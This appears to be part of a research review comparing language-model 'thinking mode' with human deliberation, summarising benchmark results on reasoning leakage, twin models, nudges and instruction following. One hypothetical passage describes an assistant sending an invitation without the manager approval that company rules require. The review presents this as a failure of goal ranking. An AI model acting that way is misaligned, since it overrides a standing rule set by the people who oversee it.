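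The researchers built a small online grocery with six categories, such as milk and pasta, and two products in each. They adapted it from an experiment with human shoppers. Agents based on six commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic visited the shop through a web browser, with instructions to buy their preferred product in each category for a meal with friends. Half the agents ran with reasoning off and half with reasoning set to high effort. A third of the agents saw no nudge, a third found one product in each category already selected, and a third saw one labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The 3,600 agents made six choices each, for a total of 21,600.

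The researchers nudged half the agents towards one product in each pair and half towards the other. So if the nudge had no effect, agents would choose the product they were nudged towards half the time, even if one product looked better.

| Condition | Target chosen, reasoning off | Target chosen, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | About 50% | About 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
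| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Both changes went in the predicted direction. High reasoning roughly halved the odds that an agent kept the preselected product and raised the odds that it followed the satisfaction label by about 70 per cent. The effects varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84 per cent of the time with reasoning off and 48 per cent, about chance, with it on. GPT-5.4-mini's rate of following the satisfaction label rose from 91 to 99 per cent, while the larger GPT-5.4 showed no such increase.

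This is the best behavioural evidence for the comparison, because the theory predicted two opposite effects and both appeared. But the second effect has a simpler explanation. The user gave no criteria for choosing, and customer satisfaction is relevant when buying milk, so a model that reads the page more carefully should use it, whether or not it has anything like System 2. The change was also only two percentage points, since nearly every agent followed the label anyway.

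In the original experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thought were only slightly less likely to keep the default, and the pattern was inconsistent. The agents' behavior matched the theory's predictions more closely than people's behavior did.

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* also reports that more reasoning can make the strongest models less sensitive to nudges, but it costs much more. For GPT-5 with a preselected option, low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort cost more than 100 times as much as minimal.

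### Objections from psychology and from the design of models

Some psychologists doubt that human thought comes in two kinds. In 2009, Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that the traits usually attributed to each kind don't reliably occur together. A process can be fast and conscious, or automatic and logical. Five traits with two values each allow 32 combinations, and the popular version of the theory holds only if nearly all thought falls into two of them. Evans and Stanovich replied by defining the types only by whether a process runs automatically (Type 1) or requires working memory (Type 2), which makes the theory easier to defend but less useful for AI. If speed isn't part of the definition, a slower answer from a model isn't evidence of Type 2 thought.

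*When fast logic meets slow belief* shows that the traits assigned to each mode don't always occur together. Participants judged either whether a conclusion followed logically or whether it was believable. When logic and belief conflicted, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points for judgements of logic, as expected if belief comes first. But it also fell by 12 points for judgements of belief, which didn't require logic. In another experiment in the same study, the interference was larger for judgements of belief than for judgements of logic. Logic can evidently come to mind quickly enough to interfere with judgements of belief.

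Thinking slowly doesn't give people general logical ability either. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that people who answered the selection task more slowly did better than chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, call the two systems a useful metaphor and treat fast and slow thought as the ends of a spectrum.

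Hybrid models usually use the same weights for both modes, so switching modes doesn't bring in a second, more careful reasoner to check the first. This alone doesn't refute the comparison with human deliberation, since a single brain also does both kinds of thinking and a reasoning trace can serve as a sort of working memory.

In Kahneman's account, a person's own mind also decides when to slow down, whereas a user or a router often makes that choice for a model. This weakens the comparison, though less so for models with adaptive thinking, which determine when and how much to reason. But that choice depends on what training rewarded, and a short trace before an easy answer may reflect a penalty on tokens more than any check of whether the answer looked wrong.

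### Three things that "slow thinking" can mean

When people say that someone thought carefully before acting, they may mean that the person worked through the details, put the important matter first, or remembered which obligation came before the others. Kahneman's System 2 covers all of these. For a model they are separate abilities:

- **Writing more** means producing a longer trace before an answer.
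- **Task prioritisation** means deciding which of several tasks to attempt, in what order and with how much effort.
- **Goal ranking** means having a stable order among goals or instructions that decides which one wins when they conflict.

Suppose a company's assistant gets three jobs at four o'clock, in this order: format a long bibliography due next month, correct the date on an invitation that must reach 200 guests by five, and suggest a name for a quiz team. The company has a standing instruction to send nothing outside without a manager's approval. The user has told the assistant to send the invitation by five, whatever happens, and the manager is away.

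Say that the assistant has 4,000 tokens for everything, and that the jobs have these costs and values:

| Job | Tokens needed | Value if done |
|---|---|---|
| Bibliography | 4,000 | 3 |
| Invitation | 500 | 10 |
| Team name | 200 | 1 |

In thinking mode, the model might start at the top of the list, check every reference and produce a perfect bibliography. The extra writing would prevent mistakes that the model would make in direct mode, but it would use the whole budget to gain 3 points, when 700 tokens on the other two jobs would gain 11.

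If the model has enough tokens for all three, it reaches the invitation, writes a long trace about the two instructions, and sends the invitation because the user's instruction came last in the prompt. If the programmer reverses the order, the model writes an equally long trace and waits for approval. Like Wason and Evans's participants, it offers a good reason each time, but it still has no stable ranking of its goals.

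The difference can be put in a formula. If v(i) is the value of job i, e(i) the tokens spent on it and p(i, e(i)) the chance of success with that many tokens, the expected total is

V = Σ v(i) · p(i, e(i)), with Σ e(i) ≤ B

where B is the token budget. Writing more raises e(i) and, on suitable jobs, p. Task prioritisation divides B among the jobs. Goal ranking helps to fix the values themselves. If the company's rule wins, sending the invitation without approval is worth less than nothing, and the best action is to prepare it and keep trying to reach the manager.

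People don't always direct their effort well either, but there is evidence that they often do. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12 million games and found that players thought longer in positions where further thought was more useful. The relationship was stronger in better players, so part of their skill seems to be choosing when to think, rather than simply thinking for longer.

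### What each claim predicts

A same-weights comparison can test the three claims separately, as long as the jobs, instructions and total budget also stay the same.

| Claim | Prediction for thinking mode | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing more improves answers | Higher accuracy on single jobs, mainly where each step depends on earlier ones | No gain on such jobs |
| Thinking improves task prioritisation | More of a shared budget goes where it adds most value | Effort still follows the order of the list |
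| Thinking improves goal ranking | The instruction with the higher rank wins more often, whatever the order or wording | The winner still changes with order or wording |

The second test has to account for better answers. If thinking mode doubles the success rate on every job, total value will rise even if the model divides its effort as badly as before.

The strongest version of the comparison with human deliberation predicts all three improvements. The computational view predicts the first. It predicts the second or third only where working out the best order or the right rule takes several dependent steps. On the view that training brings out existing ability, which improvements appear depends on what training rewarded. Reinforcement learning on one checkable problem at a time rewards right answers but gives a model little practice in dividing a budget between jobs or choosing between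 two people's instructions.

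## Which tasks improve when only the thinking mode changes

Researchers have tested the claims about priorities and goals far less often than the claim that writing more improves answers. Thinking mode raises accuracy on many tasks, but the size of the gain depends on the task, the model, and what the experimenter counts as answering without thinking.

### Four designs for measuring the gain

The oldest design is a prompt contrast, in which the experimenter gives a model the same questions with two different instructions, such as "think step by step" and "just provide the answer", and compares the scores. This works on any model, including one with no thinking switch. But the instruction changes along with the reasoning steps, so the wording itself could affect the scores. Sin and colleagues found that merely asking for a justification after the answer can raise accuracy. The contrast also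 fails if the model reasons even when told to just provide the answer.

A same-weights comparison runs a hybrid model with thinking on and off. It measures what users gain by turning thinking on, but not how well the model would perform if its developer had trained it only to answer directly. A developer who cares mostly about thinking mode may leave direct mode weaker than it needs to be, which would exaggerate the gain.

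Twin models avoid that problem. The experimenter trains two copies of one base model on the same questions, one with reasoning traces before the answers and the other with answers alone, so neither has to learn two ways of responding. But the difference between the twins combines two effects, because the copy trained on traces writes steps when it answers and has also learned from far more text. Training twins is expensive too, so experimenters keep them small.

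A meta-analysis looks for a pattern in the differences that other researchers have reported, so it can cover more tasks than any single experiment. But it inherits the flaws of those studies, and researchers who propose a prompting method are more likely to publish results for the tasks on which it worked. Most of the models are also out of date by the time there are a hundred papers to pool.

### A paired comparison on 200 questions

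Suppose a hybrid model answers 200 questions once in each mode:

| | Right in thinking mode | Wrong in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Right in direct mode | 108 | 12 |
| Wrong in direct mode | 30 | 50 |

Direct mode answers 120 of the 200 questions correctly, or 60 per cent, and thinking mode answers 138, or 69 per cent. Thinking mode corrects 30 of direct mode's wrong answers but misses 12 questions that direct mode got right, for a net gain of 18 questions, or 9 percentage points.

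The 158 questions on which the modes did equally well can't show which mode is better. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 42. If the mode made no difference, about 21 of those would fall on each side. With b repaired answers and c spoiled ones, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 6 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.006). Both modes answered the same questions. Someone who instead treated the 60 and 69 per cent scores as coming from separate samples would get p ≈ 0.06 and might report no clear difference.

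The same net gain can come from very different sets of changes:

| Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 9 points | 18.0 | 0.00002 |
| 30 | 12 | 9 points | 7.7 | 0.006 |
| 80 | 62 | 9 points | 2.3 | 0.13 |

If thinking repairs 18 answers and spoils none, a user can safely leave it on. If it repairs 80 and spoils 62, it has mostly changed which questions the model gets right. In the original example, more than a quarter of the changes were for the worse, and a user who knew which mode suited each question would get 150 right instead of 138. None of this can be seen in the net gain of 9 points, so a study that reports only average accuracy leaves out the most useful part of its data.

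Some answers would also change between two runs in the same mode, so a careful experimenter runs direct mode twice and compares the answers. If 20 out of 200 answers change between those runs, perhaps half of the 42 changes between modes were not caused by thinking.

### When direct mode still reasons

Models often reason step by step in direct mode too, contrary to what these comparisons assume. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* reports that Qwen3-8B scored 63 per cent on AIME 2024 in thinking mode, using about 11,400 tokens on average, and 24 per cent in direct mode, using about 4,100. An AIME answer is a whole number between 0 and 999, which takes only a few tokens to state. The model used most of the others to work through the problem in its visible answer, sometimes stopping at a "wait" to correct itself.

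The researchers used another model, GPT-OSS-20B, to classify direct-mode responses from three Qwen3 models on three benchmarks. It labelled 92 to 100 per cent of them as containing reasoning outside the thinking block, which is usually called reasoning leakage.

*Path-Lock Expert* describes a more extreme case. Qwen3-4B wrote about 12,500 tokens per AIME problem in direct mode, three-quarters of what it wrote in thinking mode, but scored only 23 per cent, compared with 68 per cent in thinking mode. Length alone therefore doesn't produce the gain. A separate release of the same model, labelled non-thinking, wrote about 9,900 tokens and scored 63 per cent. An experimenter who trusted that label would conclude that thinking adds almost nothing on competition mathematics.

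*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* used a non-hybrid control to measure how much leakage distorts the comparison. The study trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 80,000 examples each: one only on examples with reasoning traces, one only on examples without them, and one hybrid on a mixture.

| Version | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
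|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only with traces | 86.7% | 4,341 | 33.3% | 12,325 |
| Hybrid, thinking mode | 86.1% | 4,539 | 29.3% | 12,615 |
| Hybrid, direct mode | 77.4% | 2,971 | 5.0% | 854 |
| Trained only without traces | 53.1% | 430 | 2.3% | 583 |

On MATH500, switching the hybrid to thinking mode gains 8.7 points, while the two single-purpose versions are 33.6 points apart, so the hybrid alone shows about a quarter of the difference. On AIME, where this hybrid leaked little, the gaps are closer, at 24 points for the hybrid and 31 for the single-purpose versions.

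DeepSeek-R1 wrote the examples with traces, whereas the examples without traces came from NuminaMath, an existing collection of solutions. This weakens the control, because some of the 33.6 points could come from better mathematics in DeepSeek-R1's examples rather than from the traces themselves.

*Path-Lock Expert* suggests that removing reasoning that leaks into direct answers does not have to reduce accuracy. Its design, which keeps separate feed-forward weights for each mode, halved the length of Qwen3-4B's direct answers on AIME compared with ordinary training on the same examples. Words such as "wait" almost disappeared from those answers, and accuracy rose from 35 to 45 per cent.

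The measured gap is the right one for someone choosing a setting, because it reflects what the direct mode really does, including any worked steps that leak into its answers. Someone who wants to know what written steps contribute should treat that gap as an underestimate, because it compares a long search with a shorter worked solution. Measuring that contribution requires a direct condition that allows only the final answer, like the one Baherwani and colleagues used in their filler experiments.

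### Mathematics, logic and the equals sign

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in September 2024) is the best-known survey of where step-by-step reasoning helps. It pools results from more than 100 papers and adds new experiments comparing prompts with and without such reasoning, using 14 models on 20 datasets. In both the pooled results and the new experiments, step-by-step reasoning brought large gains on mathematics and logic and much smaller ones on other tasks.

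On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, they found that direct answers were almost exactly as accurate as stepwise ones unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. An equals sign is a crude marker of questions where the model has to manipulate symbols and use earlier results in later steps, which is where the computational view predicts stepwise answers to be more accurate.

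Sprague and colleagues also separated planning from execution. In a word problem, planning means turning the story into equations, and execution means solving them. Much of the gain from step-by-step reasoning came from execution. But a symbolic solver, a program that manipulates equations, did that part better than the model did by writing out steps. A model that can call such a program might therefore have less need for a reasoning trace.

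The survey covers prompting, mostly on models from before reinforcement learning made long reasoning traces common. Those traces contain checks and second attempts that a "think step by step" prompt rarely produced in 2023, and they could help with tasks where the older, shorter steps did not.

### Twin models from 0.5 to 14 billion weights

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful twin experiment. One hybrid teacher, Qwen3-235B, answered every training prompt twice, once with thinking on and once with it off. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on one set or the other. Because the same teacher wrote both sets, the experiment avoids the weakness in the 7-billion-weight control.

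The table shows how many points of accuracy the traces added after training on 1.3 million general prompts.

| Benchmarks | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| General, multiple-choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
| Mathematics, multiple-choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |

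In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mathematics improves most, which is consistent with the older survey. The general open-ended tasks, which include reading comprehension and following instructions, also improve, but their gain shrinks from 23.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 8.1 at 14 billion, probably because larger models can read a passage well enough without step-by-step reasoning.

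The smallest model gained little from reasoning traces in mathematics. When Boizard and colleagues trained only on mathematics, the half-billion-parameter model trained with traces did worse on all four groups of benchmarks than the same model trained without them. A model seems to need some competence at the individual steps before writing them down can help.

In Boizard and colleagues' results for models with 7 billion weights, reasoning traces raise accuracy by almost the same amount on open-ended and multiple-choice mathematics benchmarks. These results don't support their conclusion that the format of the answer matters more than the subject, and that open-ended tasks benefit while multiple-choice tasks don't. The conclusion does hold for efficiency. Models with traces wrote about 7 times as much as plain ones on open-ended tasks and 10 to 15 times as much on multiple-choice tasks, so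 each point of accuracy gained took more text on multiple-choice tasks.

The overall verdict also depends on computation, because the computing power used to train a model on traces could instead train a larger model that answers directly. On general multiple-choice tasks, a 7-billion-weight direct-answer model matched a 3-billion-weight model trained on traces, with a fifth of the training computation. At equal computation, direct-answer training matched or beat training on traces in most cases, and traces became competitive only on open-ended tasks at 7 billion weights and above. Traces look better when memory is the constraint, since the 3-billion-weight model trained on them scored 55.4 per cent on open-ended mathematics, slightly more than the 14-billion-weight direct-answer model.

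Training on plain answers first and using reasoning traces for only the last 25 to 50 per cent of the data captured most of the gain.

### Sentences inside sentences

Tasks that don't look like mathematics can also benefit from step-by-step reasoning. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over." To work out who did what, a reader has to match the nouns to the verbs from the inside out, and each extra clause adds another pair to track.

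Half of the sentences describe ordinary events. The other half have the same grammar but describe unlikely events, such as mailmen prescribing medicine, so a guess based on what usually happens will be wrong. Easy questions ask who did something, while hard ones ask for the chain of events that led to an action. The table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy for two combinations of sentence type and question difficulty.

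| Nested clauses | Easy, odd content, direct | Easy, odd content, thinking | Hard, ordinary content, direct | Hard, ordinary content, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% | 99.2% | 44.5% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 93.4% | 47.3% | 78.9% |
| 3 | 66.9% | 93.4% | 38.3% | 74.6% |
| 4 | 53.0% | 93.4% | 23.8% | 67.7% |
| 5 | 51.0% | 93.1% | 23.0% | 62.8% |
| 6 | 43.0% | 91.9% | 18.0% | 58.8% |

On the easy questions, the gain from thinking rises from 4 points to 49 as the sentences get deeper. This is some of the best evidence that the number of dependent steps matters more than the subject, because only the depth changes, not the vocabulary or the kind of question.

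Thinking also made Claude rely less on plausibility. Its direct answers to easy questions were right 80.9 per cent of the time for ordinary six-clause sentences and 43.0 per cent for odd ones. Thinking cut that 38-point difference to less than 3. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't show this effect and gained more on the ordinary sentences.

Madhusudan and colleagues averaged ten runs in direct mode but ran thinking mode only once, to save money, so small differences between the modes mean little. They also compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, but these models have different weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking mode. Claude did worse with thinking on for some questions of medium difficulty.

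### Facts that keep changing

In *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested another kind of tracking, in which answers change as the model reads. They fed models a long text in chunks of 2,000 tokens and asked the same questions after every chunk. In the artificial half of their benchmark, the right answer to a question changed 4.7 times on average over 65 chunks.

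The questions were of four types. Tracking questions require following a single fact through frequent changes. Counting and comparison questions require combining information from several chunks. Bridge questions require using one changing fact to find another. For example, a ball is wherever Mary is, and Mary keeps moving. The table shows how many points thinking added.

| Question type | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
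|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | +16.7 | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Counting | +2.9 | +11.3 | +11.7 |
| Bridge | +12.7 | +12.4 | +21.2 |
| Comparison | +5.6 | +16.5 | +21.5 |
| All questions | +7.8 | +13.0 | +17.4 |

Kim and colleagues emphasise the bridge questions, which gained 15.4 points on average, but comparison questions gained almost as much (14.5), and the smaller Qwen model gained most on plain tracking. The two Gemini models fit the expected pattern better, as they had little to gain when one fact was enough and much more when several had to be combined.

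The researchers also classified the errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes missed a change completely, never giving the new answer before the next change arrived. This happened at 22 per cent of all the points at which it was asked with thinking off, and at 7 per cent with thinking on. But thinking didn't help the model keep a right answer once it had found one. Cases in which it lost the answer rose slightly, from 28 to 32 per cent.

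### A step-by-step prompt on graduate science questions

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether it was still worth telling models to think step by step. They compared prompts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times in every condition.

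Among models without built-in reasoning, the instruction to reason step by step raised average accuracy by 13.5 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 4.4 per cent gain for GPT-4o-mini could have been due to chance. Requests with the instruction took 35 to 600 per cent longer.

Part of the gain comes from the comparison condition, which required the model to answer without any explanation. Many of these models already wrote a few steps by default, so someone who never forbids steps has less to gain from asking for them.

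The researchers had 25 attempts per question, so they could also count the questions a model got right every time. That count matters more than the average to someone who needs the same right answer every time. On this measure Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1 per cent, but Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2 per cent. Perfect scores can become rarer even when the average rises. If a model's chance of answering an easy question correctly slips from 99 to 95 per cent, its chance of getting all 25 attempts right drops from 78 to 28 per cent. The slip barely lowers the average, and the model can more than make up for it by sometimes answering a few hard questions it used to always get wrong.

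Reasoning models gained almost nothing from the prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini improved by about 3 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 3 per cent worse, and responses took 20 to 80 per cent longer. The models reasoned with or without the prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether reasoning traces help on such questions. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, turning on thinking mode raised Qwen3-8B's GPQA score from 48 to 59 per cent.

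### Translation and repeated jobs

Ordinary thinking seems to add nothing to translation. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), by Sara Rajaee and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam and the AI company Cohere, compares direct translation with translation after a reasoning trace. According to Slator's *Study Finds Generic Reasoning Can Hurt AI Translation*, they tested four models, including Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on nine language pairs. Direct translation scored higher on almost all the pairs, with Farsi as the exception. The scores came from an automatic metric, and the researchers acknowledge that human evaluation would make the result more reliable.

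This does not necessarily conflict with a 2025 translation competition in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only entrant with reasoning switched on, came first for most language pairs. The other entrants were different models, so the win could be due to anything that sets Gemini apart. Comparing the same weights with reasoning on and off removes the differences other than reasoning.

The traces may not have helped because the models mostly walked through the sentence and described what they were doing, without trying alternatives or revisiting earlier choices. So Rajaee and colleagues built training traces that contained a draft, corrections to its meaning, corrections to its fluency, and a final version, in that order. Training on these traces beat both the original reasoning model and a strong direct-translation baseline. For this task, at least, the content of the steps made the difference. Better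 traces helped even when paired with weaker final translations, while better final translations in the old trace format didn't reliably help.

A model may not need to reason each time it does a recurring task. *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, a 2026 study, concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. A model condensed the logs of earlier attempts into a skill, a page of reusable instructions, which the researchers added to the prompt of GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off. The skills recovered between 55 and just over 100 per cent of the gain from thinking mode, even when the logs came only from attempts without reasoning. Much of the benefit of thinking on such tasks may therefore come from working out the same procedure repeatedly. The researchers produced each skill only once, so luck may account for some of the variation in the results.

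### What more effort buys on the models of late 2026

PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November 2026 with a score of 65. The index is an average over a set of hard tests run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. But users cannot turn off thinking in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

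GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, still had a setting without reasoning. In that setting it scored 45 on version 4.3 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)*, and it scored 53 at max effort, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The 8-point gap is similar to those for earlier hybrids. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46 without reasoning, according to Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort)* (2026), and 53 with adaptive reasoning at max effort, according to its companion page. The effort level also changed, so this isn't quite a same-weights test of thinking alone. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 60 without reasoning and 70 with it on an older version of the index.

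These gaps are modest compared with the 39 points that Qwen3-8B gained on AIME. One reason is that much of the index consists of long tasks in which a model writes code or documents and then reacts to the results, so even with reasoning off, it has plenty of visible text in which to work through the problem.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives figures for the effort settings between the extremes, using a later version of the index. The last column shows the number of extra tokens used across the whole index for each point gained over the previous level.

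| Effort | Score | Minutes per task | Output tokens | Extra tokens per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 million | – |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 million | 0.9 million |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 million | 2.5 million |
| Xhigh | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 million | No gain |
| Max | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 million | 11.0 million |

The last column is rough because the scores are whole numbers, but a point gained between xhigh and max took about twelve times as many tokens as one gained between low and medium. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests models on unfamiliar puzzles, says in its leaderboard notes that curves of this kind typically flatten.

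The cost per point gained depends heavily on the model and the task. In the next table, the GPT-6 Astra costs come from Artificial Analysis and the rest from Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026). Noeri sells specialised models and tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol as rivals to its own, so it had no reason to make them look good. Any bias should affect comparisons between one model's effort settings less than comparisons with Noeri's products.

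| Model and test | Effort | Score | Cost per task | Extra cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Intelligence Index | Low to max | 43 to 57 | $1.42 to $6.24 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, finance and law questions | Low to xhigh | 52.1 to 55.4 | $0.13 to $0.52 | $0.12 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, finance and law questions | Low to xhigh | 37.0 to 40.2 | $0.02 to $0.06 | $0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, business operations | Low to max | 29.1 to 35.8 | $0.07 to $0.39 | $0.05 |
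| GPT-6.2 Sol, business operations | Low to xhigh | 16.9 to 22.0 | $0.03 to $0.06 | $0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, legal work | Low to high | 16.3 to 18.5 | $2.35 to $6.40 | $1.84 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, legal work | Low to xhigh | 3.0 to 7.7 | $0.33 to $1.29 | $0.20 |

In every row of Noeri's results, the choice of model matters more than the effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort beats GPT-6.2 Sol at xhigh on all three tests. Some of the gains from effort are uncertain. On business operations, Claude's two scores have standard errors of 3.6 and 3.8 points, so the 6.7-point gain could be due to chance if the two runs are treated as separate samples. Since both runs used the same tasks, counting how many answers changed from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong, would show more clearly whether the gain is real.

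Effort can matter much more on open-ended professional work. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's effort settings span 407 Elo points on GDPval-AA v2, which scores finished work by comparing it in pairs. The max setting used about eight times as many tokens as low. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that size means max would win about 91 per cent of comparisons against low.

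Running a model at a higher effort setting doesn't always cost more. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. The figures, including the total cost of each run, are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
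| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the Standard harness, raising the reasoning setting from none to max added 27.5 points and cut the cost by nearly half. The cost probably fell because a model that works out the rules early needs fewer turns, and every turn costs money. None also beat low by a wide margin, which is harder to explain. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward its own notes, so with hidden reasoning off it may have done more of its thinking in those notes, which would be another case of leakage.

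The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories instead of dropping their oldest parts. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar change for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which then scored higher with fewer tokens because it retained more of each game and reasoned less before each move. For GPT-6 Astra with effort set to none, switching from the Standard harness to Provider Adapter added 61.5 points, more than twice the gain from raising effort from none to max on the Standard harness.

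## Where thinking lowers accuracy, and what longer thinking does

Thinking mode makes models worse at some tasks. The losses are mostly smaller than the gains on mathematics, and they tend to occur on tasks that require exact wording or close inspection of an image. Thinking for longer may also make a model that already thinks less accurate, but this is harder to test because models write the most on problems they struggle with.

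### Tasks on which deliberation also hurts people

People sometimes do worse when they put their thoughts into words. Describing a face, for example, can make it harder to recognise later. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether step-by-step reasoning lowers models' performance on six tasks where deliberation lowers people's. It clearly did on three of them.

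In the first task, the model saw strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether new strings followed the same rules. People tend to do this better by intuition than by trying to work out the rules. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasoned, scored 36.3 points lower than GPT-4o answering directly. These models have different weights, but step-by-step prompts also lowered the scores of individual models. The second task was to match faces. In the third, the model had to learn labels for a list of objects when the obvious rule had exceptions. With reasoning, it kept returning to the rule and needed several times as many passes through the list as it did without reasoning.

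On the other three tasks, reasoning had mixed effects. Liu and colleagues chose all six tasks because deliberation hurts people's performance on them, but reasoning clearly hurt the models on only three. They suggest that some human failures come from limits that models don't share, such as a small working memory.

Newer tests of common sense also give mixed results. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that thinking helps with questions about what a speaker means, where a literal first reading is often wrong. Thinking hurts on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model's first answer is sometimes right and a longer trace can lead it to a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) covers questions about what other people believe. Failures were associated with longer traces, and capping the trace length helped, which suggests that the length caused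 some of the failures. The models also tended to pick an answer option and work backwards to justify it. They chose wrong options less often when told to reason first and then look for a matching option.

### Instructions that need an exact form

IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, has 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing at least 400 words. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on it with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and 13 scored lower with the prompt. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2 to 59.0 per cent and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 86.9 to 79.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6 to 90.2, and it also scored 90.2 with its built-in thinking mode.

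The researchers read the answers that changed and found that reasoning helped with layout and with unusual demands, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content but missed a simple rule, or added something helpful that broke one, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. Models' attention to the words of the rules was also lower when they wrote an answer after a reasoning trace. This may explain some of the failures, though the researchers did not test whether changing the attention would prevent them.

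Senthil Kumar (2026) ran a cleaner test in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, turning thinking on and off in five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Thinking lowered the share of prompts on which the model obeyed every rule by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but it changed whether the model did so on 10 to 20 per cent of prompts. In the smallest model, which had the largest drop, thinking fixed about 45 answers and broke about 64. Even that drop could be due to chance (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.07), although the share fell in all five models.

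The effect of thinking varies with the type of rule, which the average doesn't show. Senthil Kumar put five types in a "planning" group, including rules about total word count and the number of highlighted sections, and nine in a "precision" group, including rules about commas, capital letters and exact closing phrases. The remaining types were neutral. Because thinking also changed the length of the final answers, he repeated the comparison using only pairs of similar length. The table shows the effect of thinking on the share of rules obeyed, in percentage points.

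| Pairs compared | Planning | Precision | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +5.3 | −8.5 | +0.6 |
| Lengths within 30% | +4.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Lengths within 20% | +3.6 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| Lengths within 10% | +4.7 | −2.3 | +1.9 |

Much of the precision loss seems to come from longer answers, which give the model more chances to add a stray comma. However, matching answers by length removes the pairs in which thinking changed the length most, so it can't show how much of the loss was due to length.

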